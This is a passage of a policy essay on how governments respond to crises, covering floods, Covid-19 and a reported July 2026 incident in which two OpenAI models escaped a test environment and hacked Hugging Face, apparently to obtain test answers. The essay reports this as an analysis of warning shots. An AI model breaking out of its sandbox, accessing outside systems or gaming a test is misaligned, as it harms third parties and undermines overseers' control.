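Three successes in 13 floods is a rate of 23%, but the 2005 case is doubtful because the new approach had already appeared in national guidelines in 2001. If that case isn't counted as a success, the rate falls to 15%. The sample is also so small that, even if each flood were an independent test, three successes in 13 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 54%.

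The flood of 1910 killed 27 people, affected nearly every Swiss canton and caused damage equivalent to about 580 million francs, but legislators made only minor adjustments. Deaths and news coverage did not distinguish the three floods that led to change from the others. Those three were the costliest, and they occurred when organised groups already wanted a new policy. The Swiss Forestry Association, for example, had been linking deforestation to floods before the flood of 1868. This supports Kingdon's view that a crisis helps people who already have a proposal.

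Local governments seem to respond somewhat more, though narrowly. In *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide*, Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues (2022) linked 673 disasters to 3,604 protective measures that cities reported in 2018 and 2019. Disasters had a limited effect overall, but in politically stable countries that value merit in government, costly disasters led cities to take more measures against the same type of disaster. Cities that suffered frequent disasters took fewer measures against other types. A government hit by an AI-assisted cyberattack might likewise improve its cyber defences and neglect other dangers from AI.

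### Do voters reward prevention?

Elections may help explain why disasters so rarely improve policy. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending in American counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief, the money spent after a disaster. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the party about 0.77 percentage points in a county, and the party gained roughly one vote for every $27,000 of relief. The researchers detected no gain from spending on preparedness.

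Federal spending followed the same pattern. Greater disaster damage led to more relief spending but not to significantly more preparedness spending. Between 1985 and 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage, which they calculated as follows:

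1. When preparedness spending over two four-year election cycles rose by 1%, damage in the next cycle fell by about 0.105%.
2. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so this saved about $49.4 million. One per cent of preparedness spending was $6.7 million, so each dollar saved about $7.37 in one cycle.
3. The protection also lasts into later cycles. They assumed that it wears out by 6% a year and discounted future savings by 4% a year, which gives a total of about $15.

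The $15 estimate is much less certain than it looks, because the statistical error in the first step alone allows a total anywhere from about $3 to $27. It is also an average for past projects, and the next one might save less. According to *Ancestry diversity and investment in hazard mitigation* (2021), American studies that follow places over time have found savings of $1.15 to $7 per dollar. Preparedness was probably underfunded on average, but some projects lose money. One system of dunes cost $261 million and saved the government $46 million after Hurricane Sandy.

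Later researchers have disputed the idea that voters do not care about prevention. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Most people kept their preference after reading arguments for the other side. Ballot measures to fund prevention passed as often as other ballot measures. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) reports that a majority preferred prevention regardless of party, education or trust in government.

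These results are compatible with Healy and Malhotra's if voters want prevention but rarely hear about it. People notice a relief cheque more readily than a flood that was prevented. Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals, which fits this explanation but could also mean that voters simply prefer cash. *Why are Americans reluctant to invest in disaster preparedness?* (2021) likewise attributes opposition to a lack of information about the benefits rather than inexperience with disasters.

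Politicians may also underestimate how much voters care about disaster preparedness. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* reports that legislators typically think their constituents care more about relief. If so, publicising prevention could make it more politically rewarding. Until that happens, politicians seeking re-election still have a stronger reason to pay for relief. Polls showing support for AI safety rules likewise do not show that a politician who prevents an AI accident will gain votes for it.

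### Seven crises compared

Judging by well-known crises, governments respond much more strongly than they do in the disaster studies. The table includes five crises that led to large changes, or are often said to have, a cyberattack whose effects are disputed, and a school shooting after which Congress did little for almost ten years.

| Crisis | Main change | Time taken | What existed beforehand | How long it lasted |
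|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik, 1957 | NASA and federal money for science education | 10–11 months | A federal aeronautics agency and stalled education bills | NASA still exists |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Better training and an industry safety institute | 9 months for the institute | A federal nuclear regulator | The institute still operates |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Two treaties on nuclear emergencies | 5 months | The International Atomic Energy Agency and its guidelines | Both still in force |
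| September 11 attacks, 2001 | Wider surveillance powers and a new security department | 6 weeks for the powers, 14 months for the department's law | Earlier requests for similar powers and a plan for a new agency | The department remains, but some powers have lapsed |
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Stricter banking rules | 22 months from Lehman Brothers' collapse to the main US law | Central banks and international banking committees | Mostly in place, but loosened in 2018 |
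| WannaCry, 2017 | More centralised handling of cyber emergencies in Britain | No single date | A national cyber centre and UN norms | The cyber centre still operates |
| Sandy Hook shooting, 2012 | Some new state laws, but no major federal law | Over 9 years for a modest federal law | A background-check system and a bill to expand it | The federal law dates from 2022 |

The launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, harmed nobody, but it showed that Soviet rockets might soon be able to reach the United States. Congress could create NASA quickly because it built the new agency around an existing one with about 8,000 employees. Supporters of federal aid to education had failed for years to get a general bill through Congress. After Sputnik they presented such aid as a matter of defence, and in September 1958 President Eisenhower signed the National Defense Education Act.

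Comparing the two nuclear accidents helps explain when a crisis leads to an international agreement. Little radiation escaped from Three Mile Island, so other governments treated the accident mainly as an American problem to learn from. Fallout from Chernobyl spread across Europe, and the Soviet government had not warned its neighbours. In 1984 and 1985, the International Atomic Energy Agency had published voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents and giving assistance. The Soviet Union was already a member, so the agency could turn the guidelines into treaties without Moscow having to join a new organisation.

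Three Mile Island also affected the response to Chernobyl. After the accident, the American nuclear industry founded an institute whose experts inspected plants and compared their performance. After Chernobyl, operators around the world set up an association that worked similarly. An accident that changes little internationally can therefore provide a model for responding to the next one, even if political pressure fades in between.

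After the September 11 attacks, Congress passed the Patriot Act in six weeks. The Justice Department had asked for some of its surveillance powers in the 1990s, and a national commission had proposed a homeland security agency early in 2001. Officials had therefore done much of the preparation before the attacks.

Congress approved emergency money for banks within three weeks of Lehman Brothers' collapse, but permanent reform took much longer. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the scale of the response to the major economies suffering at the same time, experts broadly understanding how the panic spread, and central banks already having emergency powers. An earlier proposal also helped shape the American law. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, suggested a consumer finance agency in 2007, and Congress created one in 2010. Richard Ngo expects prepared advisers to have a similar influence.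 Not all of the reforms lasted. In 2018 Congress exempted many medium-sized banks from some of the strictest rules. Silicon Valley Bank, which had benefited from the looser rules, failed in 2023.

WannaCry was malicious software that locked computers so that attackers could demand payment. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day and disrupted over a third of the trusts that run England's public hospitals. Wilkinson and colleagues credit the attack with strengthening national cyber authorities and clarifying what states may do to each other's computer systems. The British reforms partly support the claim about national authorities, although Britain had already opened its National Cyber Security Centre the year before. The claim about state conduct is weak because the UN norms date from 2015, and the UN expert group working on them failed to agree on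 a report in June 2017.

The Sandy Hook shooting shows that preparation may not be enough for a crisis to change policy. A gunman killed 20 children and six adults at a school in Connecticut in December 2012. The federal government already required background checks for many gun purchases, polls found that about 90% of Americans wanted to extend them, and the president supported a bill to do so. In April 2013 the bill received 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. New York and Connecticut passed stricter gun laws within months, but in Congress an organised minority could block the change.

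### Which conditions make change more likely?

Wilkinson and colleagues identified four factors, including framing and existing channels for action, that suggest which crises are most likely to lead to lasting change. They expect lasting international change mainly when the problem is undeniable, the harm falls about equally on all the major powers, people accept experts' authority in the field, and institutions for coordinating a response already exist. Chernobyl suggests several more conditions: a clear cause, damage that crosses borders, a remedy experts have already worked out, and governments whose interests roughly coincide.

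These conditions are plausible, but the seven cases support some better than others. Chernobyl harmed the Soviet Union far more than the United States, yet both soon signed the treaties. The September 11 attacks hit one country and still led to enormous changes. Equal harm may help governments reach a demanding agreement, but it is not necessary for every treaty or for domestic reform. It isn't sufficient either, since Covid-19 hurt every major power and, in the view of Wilkinson and colleagues, led to few lasting international institutions.

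Existing institutions appear in every row of the table, including the rows for WannaCry and Sandy Hook. They may well be necessary for reform, but rich countries have agencies for almost everything, so their presence does not help much in predicting whether a particular crisis will lead to it. An organised group that already wants change, as in the Swiss study, is a more useful clue because such groups are less common than agencies with a relevant mandate.

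Selection bias makes lists of crises hard to interpret. Some crises are famous because of what governments did afterwards, and those that changed nothing are easier to forget. *The evolution logic and optimisation strategies of China's emergency management system*, for example, includes only events that "directly led to a major policy agenda shift". That is reasonable for studying how change happens, but such a sample cannot show how often crises cause change.

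The bias can be large. Suppose 100 severe crises occur, 20 lead to major reform, and historians remember 18 of those 20 but only 6 of the other 80. A list of remembered crises would show major reform in 18 of 24 cases, and a reader would conclude that 75% of crises lead to major reform when the true figure is 20%.

Studying only the successes can mislead in the same way about which conditions matter. Suppose 20 of 100 crises led to reform, and a suitable institution existed in all 20 of those and in 64 of the 80 failures. The institution would look essential from the successes alone, but crises with one led to reform only 24% of the time (20 of 84), barely more than the overall rate of 20%.

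Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not do a full audit of crises, and they include Covid-19 as a failure. Even so, three main case studies are too few to separate the effects of four conditions. Hindsight is also a problem, because an agency that handled a crisis well will look as if it had legitimate authority all along.

### Large changes can also be bad ones

The speed of the response to September 11 had drawbacks. The government used the Patriot Act to justify collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. In 2014 a federal oversight board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection the following year, almost 14 years after passing the act.

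The new focus on terrorism may also have reduced protection against other dangers. Healy and Malhotra found that federal spending on preparing for natural disasters fell from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 in the three years before the 2004 election. These figures exclude fire department grants, most of which were related to terrorism. With those grants included, spending rose to $3.55. Some of the equipment they paid for would have helped in a flood or an earthquake, but in the years before Hurricane Katrina struck in August 2005, the government had shifted money towards the most recent disaster and away from more familiar ones.

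Sputnik led to valuable spending on science, but it also fed the belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The United States expanded its missile programme, and by late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Americans were ahead. A demonstration by a foreign AI developer could have a similar effect if officials took one impressive system as proof of a general lead.

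Rapid reform can also exclude people it affects. After the financial crisis, wealthy countries dominated the bodies that wrote the new international banking rules. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that many poorer countries suffered from the crisis but had little influence over the remedies.

Whether governments learn the right lesson from a crisis may depend on how closely the next one resembles it. *Progress and gaps in climate change adaptation in coastal cities*, a review covering 199 cities, found that most protective measures were designed for past and present hazards rather than future ones. But *Adapting to Flood Risk* (Gandhi, Kahn and colleagues, 2022) found that cities with more experience of floods suffered less from new ones. A city can prepare for its next flood by studying its last one, because water behaves similarly each time. AI systems change quickly, so rules written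 after one incident may not cover the abilities that cause the next.

### What base rate is defensible?

It seems reasonable to estimate that a single severe event has a 10–30% chance of leading to large and lasting change in national policy. The estimate rests mainly on the Swiss floods. The study of 85 countries is a reason not to go much higher, and the famous cases cannot raise the estimate much because they are famous partly for the changes that followed. The range is a judgement, and the evidence is also consistent with 5% or 40%.

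Smaller responses, such as an inquiry or an extra grant, are much more common. Greater official attention is common too, as Birkland found, but it often fades before a law passes. Changes that are large, lasting and well designed must be rarer than the 10–30% for all large, lasting changes, since some of those are mistakes. Binding international agreements are probably rarer too, because several governments have to want the same thing at once.

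A slow takeoff could produce several severe incidents. If each had an independent 20% chance of leading to a large change, five incidents would give a 67% chance of at least one (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). But the chances may not be independent. Suppose one government in five would act after any severe incident, while the other four would always refuse. The chance that a randomly chosen government acts would then be 20% whether there was one incident or five. The true probability after five incidents is probably between 20% and 67%, because elections, new proposals and changes in public opinion can lead a government that refused the first time to act later.

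AI crises could lead to lasting change more often than floods do. Swiss politicians responded cautiously to the flood of 1876, partly because recent legal reforms already seemed to meet the demand for action. AI has fewer established rules, so a crisis would expose more obvious gaps. People may also react more strongly to harm caused by a company or a foreign state than to harm from a natural disaster. The US government's restrictions on Claude Fable 5 show that officials can act within days, but those restrictions were temporary.

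Other features of AI make change less likely, including disputes over blame, quick repairs by companies, lobbying and competition with China. If opponents of regulation can block a bill, AI legislation could resemble gun control more than banking reform.

Even a successful reform may come too slowly. Switzerland passed its main river law nine years after the flood of 1868, and the United States took 22 months to pass its main banking reform. At the pace METR has measured, AI would become far more capable during either delay. Congress acted faster after September 11, but many members voted for the Patriot Act without time to read it.

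## What did Covid-19 show about how governments meet a growing threat?

Writers on slow takeoff compare AI with Covid-19 more often than with any other crisis. The pandemic makes governments easier to compare than floods or earthquakes do, because nearly every government faced the same virus within a few months. Their results differed enormously. By the end of 2020 Covid had killed about 900 people in South Korea and more than 70,000 in Britain, which has only about 30% more people.

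### Krakovna's argument

The best-known version of the comparison is *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020) by Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind. People who find a slow takeoff reassuring expect institutions to learn from weaker AI, act on warning signs and agree in time that the problem is serious. Krakovna argued that the pandemic had offered the same opportunities and that most institutions had wasted them:

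- Governments had fought SARS, a related virus, in 2003, but what they learned did not prepare them for a virus that people could spread without symptoms.
- Western countries had at least a month of warning while the epidemic grew in China. Most did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or expand testing.
- Some people still dismissed the virus as "overblown" in March 2020. A government that wanted to act in time had to act before there was agreement, and risk appearing to overreact.

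Krakovna expected similar failures with AI. More advanced systems may go wrong in ways that weaker ones did not, the danger is less tangible than a disease, and sceptics can keep dismissing each advance as not real AI. Michael Leavitt, then the US health secretary, described the political problem in 2006, when he said that anything officials say before a pandemic is "alarmist" and anything they say afterwards is "inadequate" (quoted in the London Review of Books). Krakovna concluded that unless institutions improve, a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one.

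In a later update, Krakovna wrote that Britain had delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant because politicians did not want to "cancel Christmas". But she thought governments had reacted faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus. This gave her some hope that institutions improve with practice, at least when a new warning resembles an earlier one.

South Korea's experience supports that hope. In 2015 an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, killed 38 people there. The government then changed the law to let laboratories use unapproved tests in an emergency, and officials approved the first Covid test on 4 February 2020. American regulators did not let most laboratories use their own tests until 29 February. A small outbreak was enough to improve South Korea's preparations, though it helped that the next threat was so similar.

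### Was the pandemic more like a fast takeoff?

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, argued in a comment on Krakovna's post that the pandemic was more like a fast takeoff. The virus appeared suddenly, whereas in a slow takeoff AI would already be doing much of the economy's work and would be as obvious to people as cars are. Establishing that Covid was worse than seasonal flu took months of data analysis, and most of its victims were old.

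Another commenter replied that pandemics were a familiar danger after swine flu, bird flu and Ebola, and that most Western governments had still not taken basic precautions, even though Bill Gates had called for preparation. Krakovna agreed, and compared the years before 2020 to a slow takeoff and the response during 2020 to a takeoff lasting months. She also doubted that people would agree about AI's dangers once they could see it in use, since those with a harmless household robot might take it as proof that the worries were overblown. Events since then support both sides. AI is now in everyday use, but Claude Mythos still caught the US government unprepared.

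Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, gave three reasons in the Alignment Newsletter to expect a better response to AI:

1. Covid brought many new problems, such as broken supply chains. Shah expected the causes of misalignment, in which AI pursues goals its developers did not intend, to stay much the same as systems become more powerful.
2. Governments will have longer to make decisions about AI.
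3. People can prevent dangerous AI from arising, which is not really possible with pandemics.

The commenter Raemon objected that many of the failures over Covid were simple and familiar. For example, American regulators obstructed testing, and governments waited about three weeks to lock down after basic arithmetic showed the need. Shah conceded that this weakened the first reason but not the other two. Krakovna disputed the third, because governments can make pandemics less likely by improving laboratory safety and reducing contact with wild animals.

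A slower-growing threat makes it easier for governments to respond in time with emergency orders, but not necessarily with laws. Shah estimated that most institutions took about two months to act on Covid. An outbreak that doubles every three days grows about a millionfold in two months, while the length of tasks AI can complete would grow only about 37% at the pace METR has measured. But laws can take years to pass, and AI would become far more capable over those years. Shah also warned that AI might never produce a clear crisis that makes governments hurry.

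Shah and Raemon also disagreed about institutions. Raemon expected AI decisions to suffer from the internal politics of technology companies, or from ordinary government failures if the military took over. Shah thought people working on AI governance were more competent than Raemon's view implied, and that institutions might try terrible policies, notice the mistake and fix them.

### What governments did at speed

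Governments reacted to Covid late, but much more strongly than many people expected. *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, a June 2020 essay on threats to humanity's survival, lists predictions that proved too pessimistic. In early March, most of Europe considered full lockdowns infeasible, and behavioural scientists advising the British government were nearly certain that too few people would obey one. Governments imposed lockdowns within weeks, and more people complied than expected. About four billion people, half the world's population, spent time in lockdown, according to a rough estimate in *Humanity Learned Almost Nothing From COVID-19*, an essay written almost six years after the pandemic began.

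Governments also spent money quickly. On 27 March 2020, two weeks after President Trump declared a national emergency, he signed a relief law worth about $2.2 trillion, roughly a tenth of annual US output. The Senate had passed it 96 to 0. Later laws brought federal spending on the pandemic to about $4.6 trillion. Britain paid up to 80% of the wages of workers whose employers had no work for them, and the scheme supported 11.7 million jobs.

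Covid-19 vaccines were developed faster than any before them. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine on 2 December that year. The previous record was about four years, for mumps. Governments ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work, so companies could start manufacturing during the trials. Researchers had also spent years studying the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The Week's *The pandemic showed us humanity could beat climate change, if we wanted* treats the vaccines as evidence that governments can become more capable when sufficiently motivated.

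*Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* explains the strong reaction to Covid-19 as a short-term aversion to danger, which fades when the threat is no longer imminent. According to the paper, each infected person infected an average of 3 or 4 others when no precautions were taken. European lockdowns reduced this number, called R, to between 0.6 and 0.8, and an outbreak shrinks when R is below 1. In the United States, R stayed close to 1 for months, probably because people took more care when cases rose and less when they fell.

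Whether such a reaction is enough depends on the threat. Reducing R from 3.5 to 0.7 is a cut of 80%. The same cut would have reduced an R of 2 to 0.4 and ended the outbreak quickly, but an R of 8 would have fallen only to 1.6, and the virus would have kept spreading. The essay imagines a slow takeoff in which officials ignore years of warnings and small disasters, then suddenly restrict AI development just before the crisis, or just too late.

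Nearly everyone caught Covid in the end, so lockdowns saved lives largely by keeping hospitals from being overwhelmed and by delaying infections until vaccines were ready. A sudden halt to AI development would likewise help most if researchers could use the delay to make AI safe. If Ben Pace is right that a technical solution is unlikely, a short delay would achieve much less.

### How long did the effort last?

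Governments were less willing to pay for preparation than for relief. *Humanity Learned Almost Nothing From COVID-19* compares what three programmes were meant to receive with what they had received by the time of writing:

| Programme | Planned or pledged | Received |
|---|---|---|
| The EU's health emergency authority, 2022–2027 | €4.5 billion | About €3.6 billion |
| US pandemic preparedness plan, 2022 | $88.2 billion | About $0.8 billion |
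| The international Pandemic Fund | $3 billion | $3.1 billion |

The essay gives a total of €3.28 billion for the European authority, but the yearly amounts it lists add up to €3.64 billion. A commenter pointed out that the figures don't quite support the essay's conclusion that governments made large promises and then forgot them. The Pandemic Fund received its money, the European authority still had two years left, and Congress never approved the American plan. The American failure was therefore more a refusal to commit in the first place than a loss of interest. The plan would have cost about 2% of what Congress spent on the emergency, a gap similar to the one Healy and Malhotra found between relief and preparedness spending for natural disasters.

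Covid also became a partisan issue. Many of the Americans who refused the vaccines supported Trump, although his administration had paid to develop them. By early 2022 only 64% of American adults had received two doses, and Frum writes in *Why the COVID Deniers Won* that nearly 320,000 more people would have lived if every adult had. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, predicted in a comment on Krakovna's post that AI risk would also become partisan, and that dangerous AI would easily find human allies to help block an effective response. *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, a retrospective on the pandemic, predicts that misinformation about AI will spread as soon as the technology affects real politics. Current public support for AI safety rules might therefore not survive an election in which one party adopts the issue.

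The same retrospective argues that AI policy is useless for making AI safe unless governments become far more competent. It also argues that crises usually end in middling results, so people should expect neither a ban on advanced AI nor the worst catastrophe. A commenter objected that if AI is dangerous enough, the middling result could itself be extinction. Evidence from past crises about how well governments perform doesn't show how well they would need to perform to survive superintelligence.

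### Preparing for the wrong pandemic

In 2019 an international index ranked the United States and Britain as the two countries best prepared for an epidemic. Influenza topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020. But *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that British plans did not anticipate transmission without symptoms. If only people with a cough or fever stay at home, many carriers keep infecting others.

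Britain's public inquiry concluded in 2024 that officials had prepared for the "wrong pandemic", according to The Independent's *Government’s ‘fatal strategic flaws’ in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*. They had written their plan in 2011 and never updated it. The Week's *Brexit, Matt Hancock and black swans* reports that the plan relied too heavily on vaccines and antiviral drugs that would not work against Covid. It also assumed that nobody could stop a pandemic from spreading, so Britain had done little to prepare for mass testing and contact tracing.

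Besides predicting the wrong pandemic, Britain was not fully prepared for the one it had expected. In 2016 the government rehearsed an influenza pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus, which showed that the country could not cope with a large public health emergency, according to an article from Loughborough University. By 2019 the follow-up work was two years late, and officials delayed it further to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

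Governments could make the same mistake with AI. After Mythos, the US government built its review of new models around classified tests of hacking ability. A model that was poor at hacking but good at deceiving its developers could pass. Vaccine research on MERS, by contrast, was very useful for Covid because scientists had developed methods that worked on more than one virus.

### Planning for capabilities instead of predictions

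Mengesha and colleagues propose that governments ask what they would need to be able to do in many possible AI crises, rather than which crisis is most likely. If a model copied itself onto rented computers, for example, somebody would have to detect it, one agency would have to take charge, and officials would need legal power to shut it down. The British security risk assessment tends to miss such events because it excludes emerging risks more than two years away. The proposed method has four steps:

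1. Planners collect scenarios of severe AI crises. The pilot used just under 30, covering loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. Planners vary features such as whether anyone intended the harm, so that the scenarios differ as much as possible.
2. They list capabilities, each of which combines an action with a target, such as containing a model or cutting off its computing power. The pilot's list had 65.
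3. For each scenario, raters judge whether a capability is relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time and whether anything could replace it. They also rate its effectiveness and its harmful side effects.
4. The government chooses a rule for setting priorities. It might favour capabilities that help in many scenarios without severe side effects, or those it would need in the very worst ones.

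The researchers had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and they found that a government would usually have to prepare all but one of them in advance. The gap between what a government would need and what it could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 36% for cyberattacks, where existing agencies are more useful. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so a government might fail because it lacked just one.

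Coordinating institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. The exception counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed model qualified in 32%, more than any other capability. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead agency for each type of crisis now, because this costs little and doesn't require agreement about which crisis will come.

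These results are tentative because the researchers made the ratings themselves, with no more than two ratings per capability. A full exercise would need thousands of expert judgements. The choice of scenarios can also bias the results. Twelve of the 15 scenarios behind an earlier American list of emergency capabilities involved terrorism, which skewed the list towards that threat. The method shows which capabilities a government lacks, but not when to pay for them. British officials had already learned of serious gaps from Exercise Cygnus but did not close them in time.

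### Which parts of the comparison hold for AI?

Governments will probably neglect to prepare for AI as they did for Covid-19, because they also underfund protection against floods and earthquakes. It is also plausible that they will react late but strongly, particularly if AI visibly kills people. But they had several advantages in reacting to Covid-19 that they may not have with AI.

A commenter on *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* noted that staying at home protected the person who did it as well as everyone else. Many people therefore stayed at home before governments told them to. By contrast, cancelling an AI subscription does not protect the user from a dangerous superintelligence, and a developer that stops alone loses customers to its rivals. Governments also had daily counts of Covid-19 cases and deaths. Similar figures exist for job losses and cyberattacks, but not for how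 close developers are to losing control of their AI systems. A government that lifted a lockdown too early could impose another, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

The economic interests are also different. *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff* calls Covid "essentially pure threat", whereas AI brings benefits as well. Airlines and restaurants lost money because of the restrictions, but they had no stake in the virus itself, and governments could compensate them. AI developers earn their revenue from the technology that governments would be restricting. Countries may also fear that a rival will gain power from AI, a fear that did not arise with the virus.

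AI restrictions might also have to last much longer. Most rich countries had dropped their main Covid restrictions by mid-2022, about two years after imposing them. Limits on AI would have to last as long as the technology remained dangerous, and better algorithms could weaken them by letting developers build the same systems with less computing power. Such a long effort would be more like preparing for pandemics between outbreaks than like a lockdown, and governments did worst at preparing.

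## What did the July 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face incident change in politics?

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had left their closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human had directed them to do so. The incident is the best test so far of whether a warning shot prompts governments to act, because it revealed a serious danger while doing little damage. By early December, the incident and the events that followed it had produced plenty of attention, many proposals and some voluntary commitments, but no federal law. Each of these four responses is harder to get than the one before.

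### What the incident seemed to show

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack, apparently to get the answers to the test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had put on general sale on 9 July, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. They reached some internal data and credentials before Hugging Face shut them out. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose AI was responsible, and OpenAI seems to have learned of the break-in only then, about a week after it happened. *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, calls the incident the first publicly known case of its kind.

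People immediately disagreed about what had gone wrong. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) describes three reactions. Enthusiasts, including the head of Hugging Face, marvelled that AI could do this on its own. Campaigners against superintelligence saw the danger they had predicted. Many security specialists blamed OpenAI, which had lowered the models' safeguards for the test, and one called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off".

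Klonick agrees with the specialists. She argues that OpenAI's account doubled as an advertisement for its models, and that it led politicians to focus on controlling an overpowerful machine when the evidence suggested a company had cut corners. She would prefer mandatory incident reports, independent audits of how companies run their tests, and liability for harm to outsiders. But the model's power and the company's carelessness are compatible explanations. A weaker model in the same badly built environment would probably not have reached another company, so careless testing becomes more dangerous as models improve.

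### Attention

Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, was briefed on the incident and was monitoring it within two days, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Congressman Greg Casar called for mandatory safety testing and disclosure of security incidents. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) quotes Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI as saying that people in Washington were "already freaking out quite a bit". Leahy had an interest in saying so, but the bills proposed over the next few days suggest he was not exaggerating much.

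The incident drew attention partly because it harmed another company. An OpenAI employee told *TIME* that related incidents had been happening inside the company "for a while". A company can more easily keep quiet about a model that misbehaves on its own servers than about one that attacks somebody else. If the two models had stayed within OpenAI's network, Congress might never have heard of them. The number of warnings governments get therefore depends on who is harmed as well as on how often AI misbehaves.

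Polls do not show how much the incident changed public opinion. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies. The article does not date the poll, and the Gallup survey of October 2025 asked a different question, so comparing the two would not show whether opinion changed. But public support was already so high before July that it had little room to rise, and a lack of it was never the main obstacle to a law.

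### Proposals

On 23 July, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would cover only systems that took more than $100 million in computing power to train. If the operator offers the system to others, it must also have earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Developers would have to keep the ability to shut these systems down, and would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or a shutdown.

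The government could fine a company up to $2 million for each day it broke these rules, and up to $20 million a day if it ignored an emergency order. At the higher rate, a company that just met the revenue threshold would lose a year's revenue from the system in 25 days.

The bill might not have applied to the incident that drew attention to it. It excludes incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and this break-in began in a test. It also covers only systems that a company offers to others, and the break-in involved an unreleased model. A lawyer could argue that the bill still applied because the damage happened outside the test and GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale. Even if it did apply, a power to order a shutdown is little use while nobody knows that anything is wrong. The 15-day limit would not have helped much either, since OpenAI disclosed the break-in about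 five days after Hugging Face's announcement.

At the same time, six House members from both parties proposed a second bill, probably the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It would require developers of the most powerful models to undergo security audits by firms accredited by the Commerce Department. Audits are closer than a kill switch to what Klonick wanted, because an auditor might have found the weakness in OpenAI's test environment before the incident.

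The Stop Rogue AI Act followed the July incident and others in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, took unauthorised actions during tests. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* reports that Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler wanted to give the government's standards agency a year to write security standards for organisations that use such agents. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them. The bill deals mainly with agents already used in offices rather than with experiments inside AI laboratories.

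By mid-September, senators' proposals included an AI kill switch bill from John Kennedy, a ban on superintelligence from Bernie Sanders and a safety bill from Josh Hawley, but none had a date for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing their leaders to hold a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

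### The developers ask for limits

On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI does the work of improving AI. Building these tools would not commit anyone to using them. But the signatories were asking for a way to slow their own industry, and employees know more than outsiders about what their companies' unreleased models can do.

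On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for a slowdown and more oversight. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported its general direction.

All of them except Musk spoke again on 30 November. VandeHei and Allen report that Amodei's second essay was more specific. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, government evaluators inside the laboratories, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Laboratories would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each threshold. Hassabis endorsed the British plan for a global pact.

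Anthropic also slowed down slightly on its own. Amodei said it had pushed back its releases and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. At the rate METR has measured, the length of tasks that AI can complete grows by roughly a third of a doubling in that time. A company that waits much longer alone risks losing its lead to rivals, which is why Amodei wants a rule that binds everyone.

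### Voluntary commitments

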